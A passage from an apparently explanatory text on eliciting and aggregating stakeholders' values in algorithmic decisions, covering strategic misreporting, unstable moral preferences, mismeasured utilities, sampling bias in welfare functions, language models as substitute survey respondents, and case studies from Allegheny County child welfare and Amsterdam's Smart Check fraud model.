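| Compromise programming | The smallest distance from everyone's u | Smaller loan |

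The sum picks the full loan because the applicant's large gain outweighs the bank's poor result. The other functions all penalise leaving one party with very little.

The system chooses among the functions by scoring each on measures such as accuracy, profit and demographic parity, using weights that users set. This moves part of the value judgement to a later stage. It also brings back the problem with Borda voting. The system scales each measure from the worst function to the best, so adding a bad function can change the order of the others.

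Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two public datasets. The lending case used Lending Club records, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator choosing between a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal. Strategies with a single aim did well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity. Better predictions raised accuracy and profit but did not clearly change how the compromise functions compared. Making the bank and the applicant more self-interested increased the conflict between performance and fairness. The health case used a randomised experiment on home visits and infants' cognitive scores. A strategy that only maximised scores recommended visits for every child. The compromise functions also took into account a care provider's costs, a policymaker's concern for equity and a parent's interest in the child.

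The researchers created these preferences by writing typical reward functions for each role and adding random noise. They leave elicitation from real stakeholders to future work. They also say that the 0-to-1 scale involves no loss of generality. This is wrong for the sum and for maximin, because the scale makes the bank's worst result on one loan count as being as bad as an applicant's financial ruin. By choosing this scale, the researchers made the same judgement that the lender faced when it rescaled its survey answers.

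### When people also report a dislike of inequality

In the methods described so far, each person reports only how the decision affects them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a critique of systems that assign students to schools, argues that participation based on individual preferences can hold back distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) offer one such way in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, where people report both how much they value the goods a planner is allocating and how much they dislike inequality.

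Their example uses a standard model from behavioural economics. A person's overall value is

v = u − αA − βB,

where u is their utility from what they receive, A is how far they are behind those who are better off, and B is how far they are ahead of those who are worse off. Both gaps are averages over all the other people. (This α belongs to one person and is separate from the planner's inequality aversion in alpha fairness.) The planner then maximises the total of v instead of the total of u.

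Suppose Ana and Ben can share a plot of land worth 10 to her and 8 to him. Maximising total utility gives Ana all the land. Maximising the total of v does the same if both people's α and β are 0.05, but at 0.1 it splits the land so that each person gets a utility of 4.44. Compared with giving Ana everything, the split lowers total utility from 10 to 8.89 but raises the total of v from 8 to 8.89. The switch is abrupt because land moves to Ben only when Ana's β plus Ben's α exceeds (10 − 8)/(10 + 8), or about 0.11.

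Shirali and colleagues prove that when the dislike of inequality is mild, the largest possible loss of total utility rises in proportion to that dislike, and that as a share of the total it doesn't grow with the number of people. One person can lose a far larger share of their own utility. With n people who want much the same things, someone who would have received nearly everything can end up with about 1/n of it. The others may have wanted exactly this, but it means that a small average loss doesn't rule out a large loss for one person.

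The results are theoretical, and the researchers did not ask anyone for an α or a β. There is also a moral objection to counting α at all, since disliking being behind can be envy, and Harsanyi thought social welfare should exclude envy and malice. A planner who agrees could ask only for β. If the planner's welfare function is already inequality-averse, adding α or β risks counting the same concern twice.

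### Strategic answers

People who know how a rule combines their answers may exaggerate. In the group of 100 borrowers, truthful reports give an average b of 8 and a threshold of 0.62. Suppose the survey accepts any value from 0 to 20 and each group acts together. The savers, who want a threshold of 0.50, will report 0, and the others, who want 0.75, will report 20. The average then falls to 6 and the threshold to 0.55, which is closer to what the savers, who are the majority, want.

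The effect can be much stronger when each answer is a set of weights. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) used 18 million paired comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They fitted weights to each visitor's choices, then averaged the weights across visitors. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this averaging for a population with a majority and a minority, each united in its views.

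Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. Under the paper's formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of disputes when the two groups' weights are unrelated (at 90 degrees to each other), and only 13 per cent when they are nearly opposite (at 150 degrees). If both groups answer strategically, there may be no stable outcome. If there is one, the majority wins every dispute, because only the direction of the averaged weights matters and the majority can always misreport its own weights to get the direction it wants. Real groups are less united and less well informed than the result assumes, so it shows a weakness in the method more than it predicts what will happen.

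Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when there are at least three possible winners and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule that has no dictator and doesn't use chance sometimes rewards a voter for giving a false ranking. In Lee and colleagues' food donation algorithm, a charity in a very poor area could gain from nearly every vote by overstating how much poverty matters. Lee and colleagues thought manipulation virtually impossible because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. Their reasoning holds for anyone trying to win one particular delivery, but the charity wouldn't need to predict donations to benefit.

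Several things can limit strategic answers:

- **Medians.** Thresholds lie on a line, and people like them less the further they are from their favourite. In that case nobody can gain by misreporting to a median, since a borrower who already wants a higher threshold can't move it by asking for a still higher one. The cost is that the median ignores the minority's stakes.
- **Chance.** If the lender draws one respondent at random and uses that person's values, everyone has a reason to be honest, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of the time. But few people would accept a lending policy that came from a lottery.
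- **Payments.** Shirali and colleagues note that charging people for the cost their answers impose on others makes honesty the best policy. This suits auctions better than decisions about people who need money.
- **Caps.** For two people bidding for goods, they also show that a limit on reported inequality aversion restricts how far anyone benefits from misstating a good's value. If the cap and a person's true aversion are both 0.05, that person has no reason to report less than 67 per cent or more than 149 per cent of the true value.

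Dividing influence in advance also protects minorities. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method that a citizens' committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used to fund cultural projects. The method turns people's votes and separate assessments by small groups into virtual money for projects, and gives participants receipts that explain the result. A minority with 30 per cent of the money can fund some projects of its own, but a lender's single threshold can't be divided this way.

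Vineis and colleagues derive a lower limit on how far the system's overall score can fall if some stakeholders distort their rewards by a fixed amount. They do not specify the constants in the formula, so the limit cannot yet be calculated for any particular compromise function.

A lender can also check reported values of b against records of what happened to people who defaulted, such as how many lost their homes, but no such record exists for λ.

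## How estimated values go wrong

Any method of combining borrowers' answers depends on those answers being right. Suppose borrowers report an average of 8 for b, the harm of default. The true figure may be different because the same people would have answered differently on another day, the question or the list of options steered them, the survey measured something other than the harm of default, or the lender asked too few people. Asking more borrowers averages out day-to-day changes and sampling error. It doesn't correct a leading question or a survey that measures the wrong thing, so a larger sample then makes the lender more confident in a wrong number.

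### Answers that change within two weeks

Most preference surveys ask each question once, so nobody can tell whether a respondent would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

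In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, at most 1 per cent of answers departed from the person's usual choice when one patient was clearly the better candidate. On three pairs of patients that divided the participants, 12 to 14 per cent did. In the smaller study, with 19 people, 10 per cent did on the one pair that really divided them. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, but the tables support 10 to 14.) Participants were far from guessing, since someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own more common answer about 41 per cent of the time over 20 repetitions. But only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

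Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Reversals were most common when a participant's own fitted weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This is a problem for elicitation, because close calls are the most informative questions. Nearly every borrower would consistently accept a loan they had a 99 per cent chance of repaying, so an interviewer would learn almost nothing about b from asking.

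Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. The gap is not a reliable measure of how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions. Even models fitted to an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 per cent, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers.

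In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. A neural network was trained on each person's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and models were both stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed after training, so some of their preferences may really have changed.

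A designer should respect real changes in what people value. The stable participants based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have got tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Their choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Across all participants, agreement between two sessions fell only slightly as the time between them grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that most of the variation was noise rather than a lasting change of view. But two weeks is a short time, and about two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks didn't complete a third session. Those who stayed may have been unusually careful.

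This much variation can decide whether a single borrower gets a loan. Suppose that on Monday an applicant judges a loan and a refusal equally good when the chance of repayment is 60 per cent, and on Thursday when it is 68 per cent. The standard gamble then gives a b of 7.5 on Monday and 10.6 on Thursday. If λ, the weight on the applicant relative to the lender, is 1, the approval threshold is 0.66 with Monday's answer and 0.71 with Thursday's, so an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying gets the loan only with Monday's.

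Averaging over many people removes most of this noise, except where opinion is evenly split. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs of patients, participants chose one patient 52.9 per cent of the time. With a margin that small, the majority could have favoured the other patient if the same participants had chosen again a week later.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum leaves out

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the model rather than the person. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about similar kidney cases and asked them to explain their choices. Many said they weighted some features more heavily than others, much as a weighted sum does. But half of them also used cut-offs or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had children but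 not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought children counted only if they, or the patient, were young.

Suppose a survey respondent gives a patient 10 points for having children, however many, and 1 point for each extra year of life. If most of the questions compare patients with no children and patients with two, the software will estimate about 5 points per child. It will rank a patient with two children above a patient with one child and three more years to live, by 10 points to 8, but the respondent would choose the second patient, by 13 to 10.

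The harm of default could easily rise sharply once the debt passes a certain level. A borrower may hardly mind small arrears but lose their home when the arrears grow too large. A model in which harm rises steadily with the amount owed would then overstate b for small loans and understate it for large ones.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while explaining them. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted information the researchers hadn't supplied. People who have to guess at missing details may guess differently next time, which would produce reversals like those in the repeated surveys.

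Keswani and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, so they can show that people reason in these ways but not how often. A weighted sum may still predict most choices well, as it did for the participant in Pittsburgh's food donation project whose fitted model predicted his choices better than the rule he had written himself. A weighted sum will tend to make mistakes on unusual combinations of features, which the survey may barely have covered.

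### How the question shapes the answer

The way a researcher guides people through a question can also change their answers. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to judge a model that allocates places on a job-coaching programme to Black and White job seekers. The students had to choose one of four measures for comparing the two groups.

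A baseline group of 54 chose directly from the list. The other 55 answered two questions about utilities. They first picked a table showing who benefits: everyone who gets a place, only those who get a place and then find work, or everyone whom the model classifies correctly. They then said whether to compare the benefits of all job seekers or only of those who would find work after coaching. Each pair of answers corresponds to one of the four measures.

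| Measure to compare between groups | Chosen directly | Chosen through utilities | Expected if students picked utilities at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share who get a place | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share who get a place, among those who would find work (equality of opportunity) | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share who get a place and find work | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The utility questions changed the results. Accuracy went from being the most popular measure to the least popular, and the share of students choosing equality of opportunity rose from 31 to 56 per cent. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the guidance helps people make more informed choices, but the shift may come more from the layout of the questions than from any thought about who benefits. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to equality of opportunity, so students who picked at random would arrive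 at it half the time, and the actual choices are statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last row most because it compares average utility between the groups under the table they considered most plausible. They report a z-score of 3.28 for the increase, but a standard test on 4 students out of 54 and 10 out of 55 gives about 1.7, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

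The students' ratings of the model's fairness also varied with the measure they chose. Each student calculated the gap between Black and White job seekers on their chosen measure, then rated the same model decisions. Those who chose accuracy found a gap of 5 percentage points and gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who chose the share who get a place and find work found a gap of 23 points and gave an average rating of 2.5. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the students chose their own measures. Still, an organisation that wants its decisions to look fair has an obvious reason to choose the measure itself.

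### When people dislike every option

A survey can also mislead by leaving out what people want. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi argue this in *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, using San Francisco's public schools as an example. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to schools. The district had hoped for more diverse classrooms, but the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. In 2018, the district voted to redesign the system.

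Some families without a car could not use the better schools on the list because no school bus ran there, so they might rank a nearby school first for that reason. A council representing African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which nobody can request by ranking existing schools. Parents also relied heavily on one another for information, and better-off White parents said their peers favoured the same few schools. Many parents who had struggled to make a list later defended it firmly as the best reflection of their child's interests, so a confident answer isn't necessarily well founded.

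Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can work well when participants have similar power and resources. Participants in lending decisions rarely do. Borrowers who can only rank thresholds have no way to ask for a lower interest rate, and a standard gamble between a loan and a refusal doesn't let them ask for one either.

Suppose default has a utility of −15 for an applicant, and refusal has a utility of −3 because it would send them to a payday lender. They will accept the bank's loan whenever their chance of repaying is above 60 per cent, because at that point the loan is also worth −3 on average. The usual formula, which sets refusal at 0, converts this threshold into a b of 7.5. This gives the right ratio for deciding between this loan and a refusal. But a regulator who took it as evidence that default is fairly mild would overlook that the loan looks attractive because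 the alternative is a payday lender.

A harder problem arises when people stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive, and Amartya Sen has long warned that people in lasting hardship may report little dissatisfaction with it. Suppose an applicant whom banks have refused for years says a repaid loan would be worth only 2 to them, but would value it at 5 once they had it. With b at 5 and λ at 1, their stated value raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75. The rule then refuses them at a 70 per cent chance of repayment, partly because earlier refusals lowered their expectations.

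Adaptation is difficult to tell from an ordinary preference. A San Francisco family that still wants the distant school but can't get there has not adapted, and some applicants simply have little use for a loan. An analyst who replaces the reported 2 with a 5 needs evidence, such as how much similar people valued a loan after receiving one. Without it, the analyst is only substituting a personal opinion for the applicant's.

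### Measuring the wrong thing

Organisations often substitute data they already have for the benefit or harm they care about. In a well-known US case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs and used them as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

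More accurate predictions can't solve this. If two patients are equally ill, but one costs $5,000 a year and the other $3,000 because they have trouble getting appointments, a perfect prediction of costs will still put the first patient ahead. Lenders face a similar temptation to measure harm by the money they fail to recover after a default, because they know that amount exactly. A borrower who sells their car to pay off the debt causes the lender no loss, but may suffer more than one who stops paying.

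The period over which an organisation counts benefits can distort them too. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score for donated livers used a five-year horizon, which critics said disadvantaged younger patients. Suppose that, over the next five years, a younger patient would live for 4 years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while an older patient would live for 2 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one. The older patient gains 2.3 years in that period and the younger one gains 0.8. But if the transplant would add 25 years to the younger patient's life and 9 to the older one's, the younger patient benefits more when whole lifetimes are counted.

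A short horizon has some advantages. The older patient in this example is in more immediate danger, and the younger one may be able to wait for another liver. Survival is also much harder to forecast over 25 years than over five. In lending, the horizon could explain the whole difference between the two values of b used so far. If default harms a borrower by 5 in the first year and by another 10 later, through years of bad credit and insecure housing, a one-year survey will give b a value of 5 and a longer one will give it a value of 15.

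An organisation can also measure exactly what it wants and still have an unfair aim. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. Each employee's contribution is the quality of their work multiplied by their hours. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer has an incentive to guess from an applicant's age and sex whether they will take leave. Removing age and sex from the data may not help if the model can infer this from other details.

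Jørgensen and colleagues therefore propose a test of the utility function. The designer first decides which features would be a legitimate basis for the decision, such as quality of work, and then imagines knowing them perfectly. The utility function is unfair if expected utility would increase when the designer also knew a protected characteristic. In this case it would increase, because two applicants with the same quality of work bring in different numbers of customers if only one of them takes leave.

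They suggest repairing the objective by subtracting from each person's hours the average for people with the same leave status. Taken literally, this gives even an excellent applicant an expected value of zero if hours depend only on leave and chance, because the difference then averages zero for everyone. Adding back the average hours of all employees fixes this, and the employer can then rank applicants by quality with no reason to guess who will take leave.

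The test still requires value judgements, because somebody has to decide which features are legitimate. A lender that counts only the profit on the current loan might pass if it treats the chance of repayment as the legitimate feature. If it also counts profit from future loans, and people who take parental leave borrow less afterwards, it fails.

### Small samples and the worst-off group

Even a well-designed survey of the right quantity has random error, which some welfare functions turn into bias. Suppose two groups both have a true utility of 10, and a survey estimates each with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower of the two estimates will average 10 − 2/√π, or 8.87. A maximin rule, which uses only the utility of the worst-off group, will therefore identify a disadvantaged group where none exists, and chance will determine which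 group it is.

Now suppose a second policy would give both groups exactly 9, and the planner knows this. The first policy is better for both groups. But in 52 per cent of surveys, at least one of its two estimates will fall below 9, and a maximin planner who trusts the estimates will choose the worse policy. A planner who compares averages will make the same mistake in 24 per cent of surveys.

Dividing people into smaller groups makes the problem much worse. If the analyst splits the same respondents into eight equal groups instead of two, each estimate has a standard deviation of 4, and the lowest of the eight will average about 4.3 even though the true value for every group is 10. Analysts have good reasons to look at small groups, such as older women without savings, but a low estimate for one of them may be mostly sampling error.

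According to *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022), an average of survey answers is unbiased, but welfare generally has no unbiased estimator, because most welfare functions don't simply add utilities up. The welfare function also determines how much precision matters, and for which groups. Total utility depends on the average precision across groups, while maximin is more sensitive to errors about disadvantaged groups, which often have the least data.

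Cousins also warns about overfitting, which means choosing a policy because of random errors in its favour. Suppose a planner compares ten policies that would all give a small group a true utility of 10, again with independent errors and a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will average about 13.1. For a larger group, also with a true utility of 10 but a standard deviation of 0.5, it will average about 10.8. A policy can therefore seem fair in the data used to choose it and turn out to be worse for a minority.

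Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's utilities together, is hard to estimate when values are near zero. In an example from an earlier paper by Cousins, *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while each member of a second group has a utility of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, welfare is the square root of p. If p is 0.01, true welfare is 0.1, but about 61 per cent of the time a sample of 50 people from the second group will include nobody with a utility of 1, and the estimate will be zero.

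With unequal weights, the sample the planner needs can be arbitrarily large. If the second group's weight is 0.05 and p is 0.0001, true welfare is 0.63, but a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of zero 90 per cent of the time. The paper finds no such difficulty in functions that combine harms and give extra weight to the larger ones, because their error is never greater than the largest error for any single group. Whether a lender records borrowers' losses or their gains can therefore affect how accurate the welfare estimate is, even when both describe the same loans.

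Random error can also change how much weight a group gets in practice. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that a planner who chooses the relative weight of two groups, then fits a model to limited data, may get the results that a different weight would have produced. In the lending example, if b is really 5 but a small survey estimates it at 8, a lender with λ at 1 will set the threshold that a λ of 0.4 would justify.

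### Language models as substitute respondents

Because surveys are slow and expensive, some researchers have asked language models to answer in place of people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on kidney allocation choices that people had made in earlier studies.

The models mostly made the same choice as people when one patient was clearly the better candidate. They matched people less well on the cases that had divided Boerstler and colleagues' participants, where most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and working hours, and less to time on the waiting list. In another set of cases, people tended to put a patient's age ahead of drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse.

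The models' answers also varied too little. On 14 pairs of patients, 17 per cent of people's answers favoured the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people chose it regularly but the models rarely did. These results compare many people with repeated answers from one model, which is the relevant comparison for anyone who plans to use that model as a panel. Giving the models a few examples of a person's choices didn't make them good at predicting that person's other choices.

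Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices per person. Fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent, but a simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 per cent. The fine-tuned models also began to toss coins, though mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed one.

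All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well come closer to human answers. The lack of variation would be dangerous even if the gap were smaller. Suppose a lender asks a model to play 100 borrowers without savings, and nearly all of the simulated borrowers put b at 8. The standard error would be tiny, so the survey would look far more reliable than a survey of 100 real borrowers whose answers were scattered around 15. The lender would approve some loans that on average leave these borrowers worse off, and could discover the mistake only by asking some real borrowers without savings.

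## Disagreement that better measurement does not remove

Even if a lender corrected every error in its survey, its borrowers would still disagree about some of the values it measures. A value is contested when informed people still disagree about it after measurement error is removed. More data and clearer questions would not shrink this disagreement.

Suppose two members of a borrowers' panel put b, the harm of default, at 5 and 15. The lender then follows up several hundred people who defaulted and finds an average harm of 12. If both members move towards 12, they had disagreed about a fact. But they may also disagree about λ, the weight on applicants relative to the lender, and the follow-up study gives neither member a reason to change their preferred λ.

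The test can mislead in both directions. A panel may converge because its most confident member wore the others down, and a factual dispute may persist because borrowers don't trust a study the lender paid for.

### Why informed people still disagree

Stakeholders' interests often conflict. Borrowers with savings do best at a threshold of 0.50 and borrowers without savings at 0.75, and each group is right about its own interests. Better data would give each group a more precise estimate of what it stands to lose, but the conflict would remain. Sometimes the parties can bargain. For example, a repayment holiday that cut b from 15 to 5 for borrowers without savings would make 0.50 the best threshold for both groups.

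People with nothing at stake can disagree on principle. Two retired judges who will never borrow from the bank may accept the same figures for all 100 borrowers but disagree about the goal. One wants the highest average benefit, which gives a threshold of 0.62, and the other wants to do the most for the worst-off group, which gives 0.75. Neither has anything to bargain with, so they can only argue or vote.

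Some pairs of goods are also incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that a false alarm can separate a family unjustly and a missed case can end in a child's death. A participant might be unable to say whether 100 needless investigations are worse than one child left in danger. If she thought them exactly equal, she would judge 99 investigations to be the lesser harm. If she still can't say, she has no exact rate of exchange. If a survey forced her to choose, her answers would be close to random, and the logistic choice model would record the two harms as exactly equal. Some philosophers reply that she does have a rate but hasn't worked it out yet.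 Either way, an analyst would represent her view better with a wide range than with the number 100.

Finally, some people reject the system itself. An applicant who thinks no bank should score people on their social media posts cannot express this through b or λ. Even an infinite weight on applicants only moves the threshold to the applicants' break-even point, and the bank still scores them.

### Should the people affected set the numbers?

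One response is that the people affected should choose the rule. The argument has three premises, each partly true: they bear its consequences, they know those consequences better than anyone else, and their consent would make the rule legitimate, which no calculation can do.

Borrowers are not the only people who bear the consequences. If those with savings chose a threshold of 0.50, the lender would lose 1.5 on the riskiest loans it approved, and future customers might pay for that through higher interest rates. In child welfare the third party is the child, who can't sit on the panel and whose interests may conflict with the parents'. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that children and future customers should have representatives because they are affected too, but a panel of everyone affected would also include the lender, its depositors and perhaps taxpayers. Who is affected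 also depends on the options. An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying has no stake in a choice between 0.78 and 0.80, but has a large one if somebody proposes 0.55. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the group the boundary problem, and someone has to settle it before the group can decide anything.

The claim about knowledge is most convincing for b. Even there, a debt adviser has seen hundreds of defaults, while a borrower may have lived through one, and a credit analyst knows more than either about how often people default. Experts go too far when they treat this knowledge as authority over λ, because neither they nor people who have defaulted know better than anyone else what λ should be.

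Consent is the weakest premise where power is unequal. A person who needs money for rent will agree to almost any lending rule, and someone applying for welfare can't apply to a competing city instead. One answer is to give such people more power, for example through a veto, but a veto also protects any existing rule, even a bad one.

Majority voting can also override a minority that has more at stake. If the 70 borrowers with savings outvote the 30 without, the threshold will be 0.50, and the minority will gain nothing on average. At a threshold of 0.75, each borrower without savings would gain 0.63, and each borrower with savings would give up only 0.31. It is hard to say that the 30 consented to this outcome. The usual democratic reply is that people consent to the procedure, expecting to lose some votes and win others. This reply is reasonable when alliances shift from one issue to the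 next, but people without savings could easily lose every vote about default.

When a loan can harm only the borrower, the lender can let applicants decide for themselves. If it is willing to lend at a 70 per cent chance of repayment, it can tell applicants their chances, and those who would lose 15 can turn the loan down. This option is not available for fraud investigations, because people cannot decline to be investigated.

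The argument therefore supports giving affected people the main say over b and a protected share in the choice of λ, but not sole control of it.

### Parents and social workers judge the same cases

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) studied these disagreements in a setting modelled on the Allegheny tool. The researchers interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, for about 90 minutes each. Participants examined synthetic cases based on the county's records and, for 14 fixed pairs, said whether a model should treat both cases alike or label only one as high risk. They also judged three fairness rules for each of five characteristics: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's sex.

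Participants supported equal error rates between groups in 67 per cent of their answers, equal shares of high-risk labels in 43 per cent, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 42 per cent. All 12 participants agreed on only one pair of cases, where they put the more serious allegation first. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted the model to treat both alike.

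Clearer questions would have removed some of this disagreement. The interviewers asked whether a fair model should label equal shares of each group high risk. Some participants thought this meant whether equal shares would be enough for fairness, while others thought it meant whether equal shares were necessary, or whether someone should force the model to produce them. One parent said no every time, although he thought similar rates would be ideal.

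More data could settle another part of the disagreement. Some of those who put the younger child first argued that small children are at greater risk because they can't explain what is happening to them, a claim researchers can check. Participants would still disagree about how to choose between accuracy and equality. One would accept lower accuracy for one group so that it matched another group's, while others thought this made no sense.

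Participants may also have differed on whether a high-risk label helps or harms a family. One student wanted people of colour to have priority because they need help most, but many critics cite the large number of Black children under investigation as evidence of bias. In a utility table, an investigation would have a positive value for the student and a negative value for the critics, so the two sides could accept the same fairness rule and still want opposite results.

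Cheng and colleagues found no difference in the pattern of answers between parents and social workers. But the study included only four parents, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not interview any who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. The study therefore can't show whether families under investigation agree with social workers.

In a later study, *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton (2022) asked 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it whether agencies should use such tools at all. They worried that predictive models perpetuate or worsen existing problems, and some of the alternatives they proposed involved little or no technology. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), human-computer interaction researchers who reviewed such tools and held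 design workshops with stakeholders have consistently found that the tools focus on the risk of maltreatment and overlook families' strengths.

The Allegheny tool draws on records from publicly funded mental health and drug services, and critics say that appearing in these records is mostly a sign of being poor. The tool's creators have defended using such data because it improves accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites the reply that this defence itself depends on values that others may contest. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), neither the county's ethical review nor its 2024 evaluation addressed whether poverty should count as a sign of risk. *Better Together?* (2025) puts the tool's accuracy score at 0.72, which means that it ranks a child who later enters foster care above one who doesn't 72 per cent of the time. Even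 a perfect score would not settle whether poverty should count.

### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud check

Amsterdam had a similar dispute over welfare fraud, after unusually thorough work on fairness. The fullest public account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

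Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records or visit someone's home unannounced, and applicants may wait longer for their money. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

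The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city called the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group's applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published figures for the model's first version that show how much depended on this definition of fairness.

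| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

The city's measure amounts to a utility table that assigns the applicant a loss of 1 for a needless investigation and 0 for every other outcome. It leaves out the debts of people whose errors go unnoticed, although the city particularly wanted to prevent those debts. The figures imply that the model missed errors in 24 per cent of non-Dutch applications and 26 per cent of Dutch ones. If a missed error harms an applicant more than about 2.2 times as much as a needless investigation, Dutch applicants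 fared worse on average. Nothing in the city's documents or the 2025 reporting indicates that anyone asked applicants how the two harms compare.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. City staff had presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more before it gave this advice in March 2022. *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. The council said that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also said that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only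 about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The developers removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. So the consultation had a real effect, but it didn't change the plan to profile every applicant.

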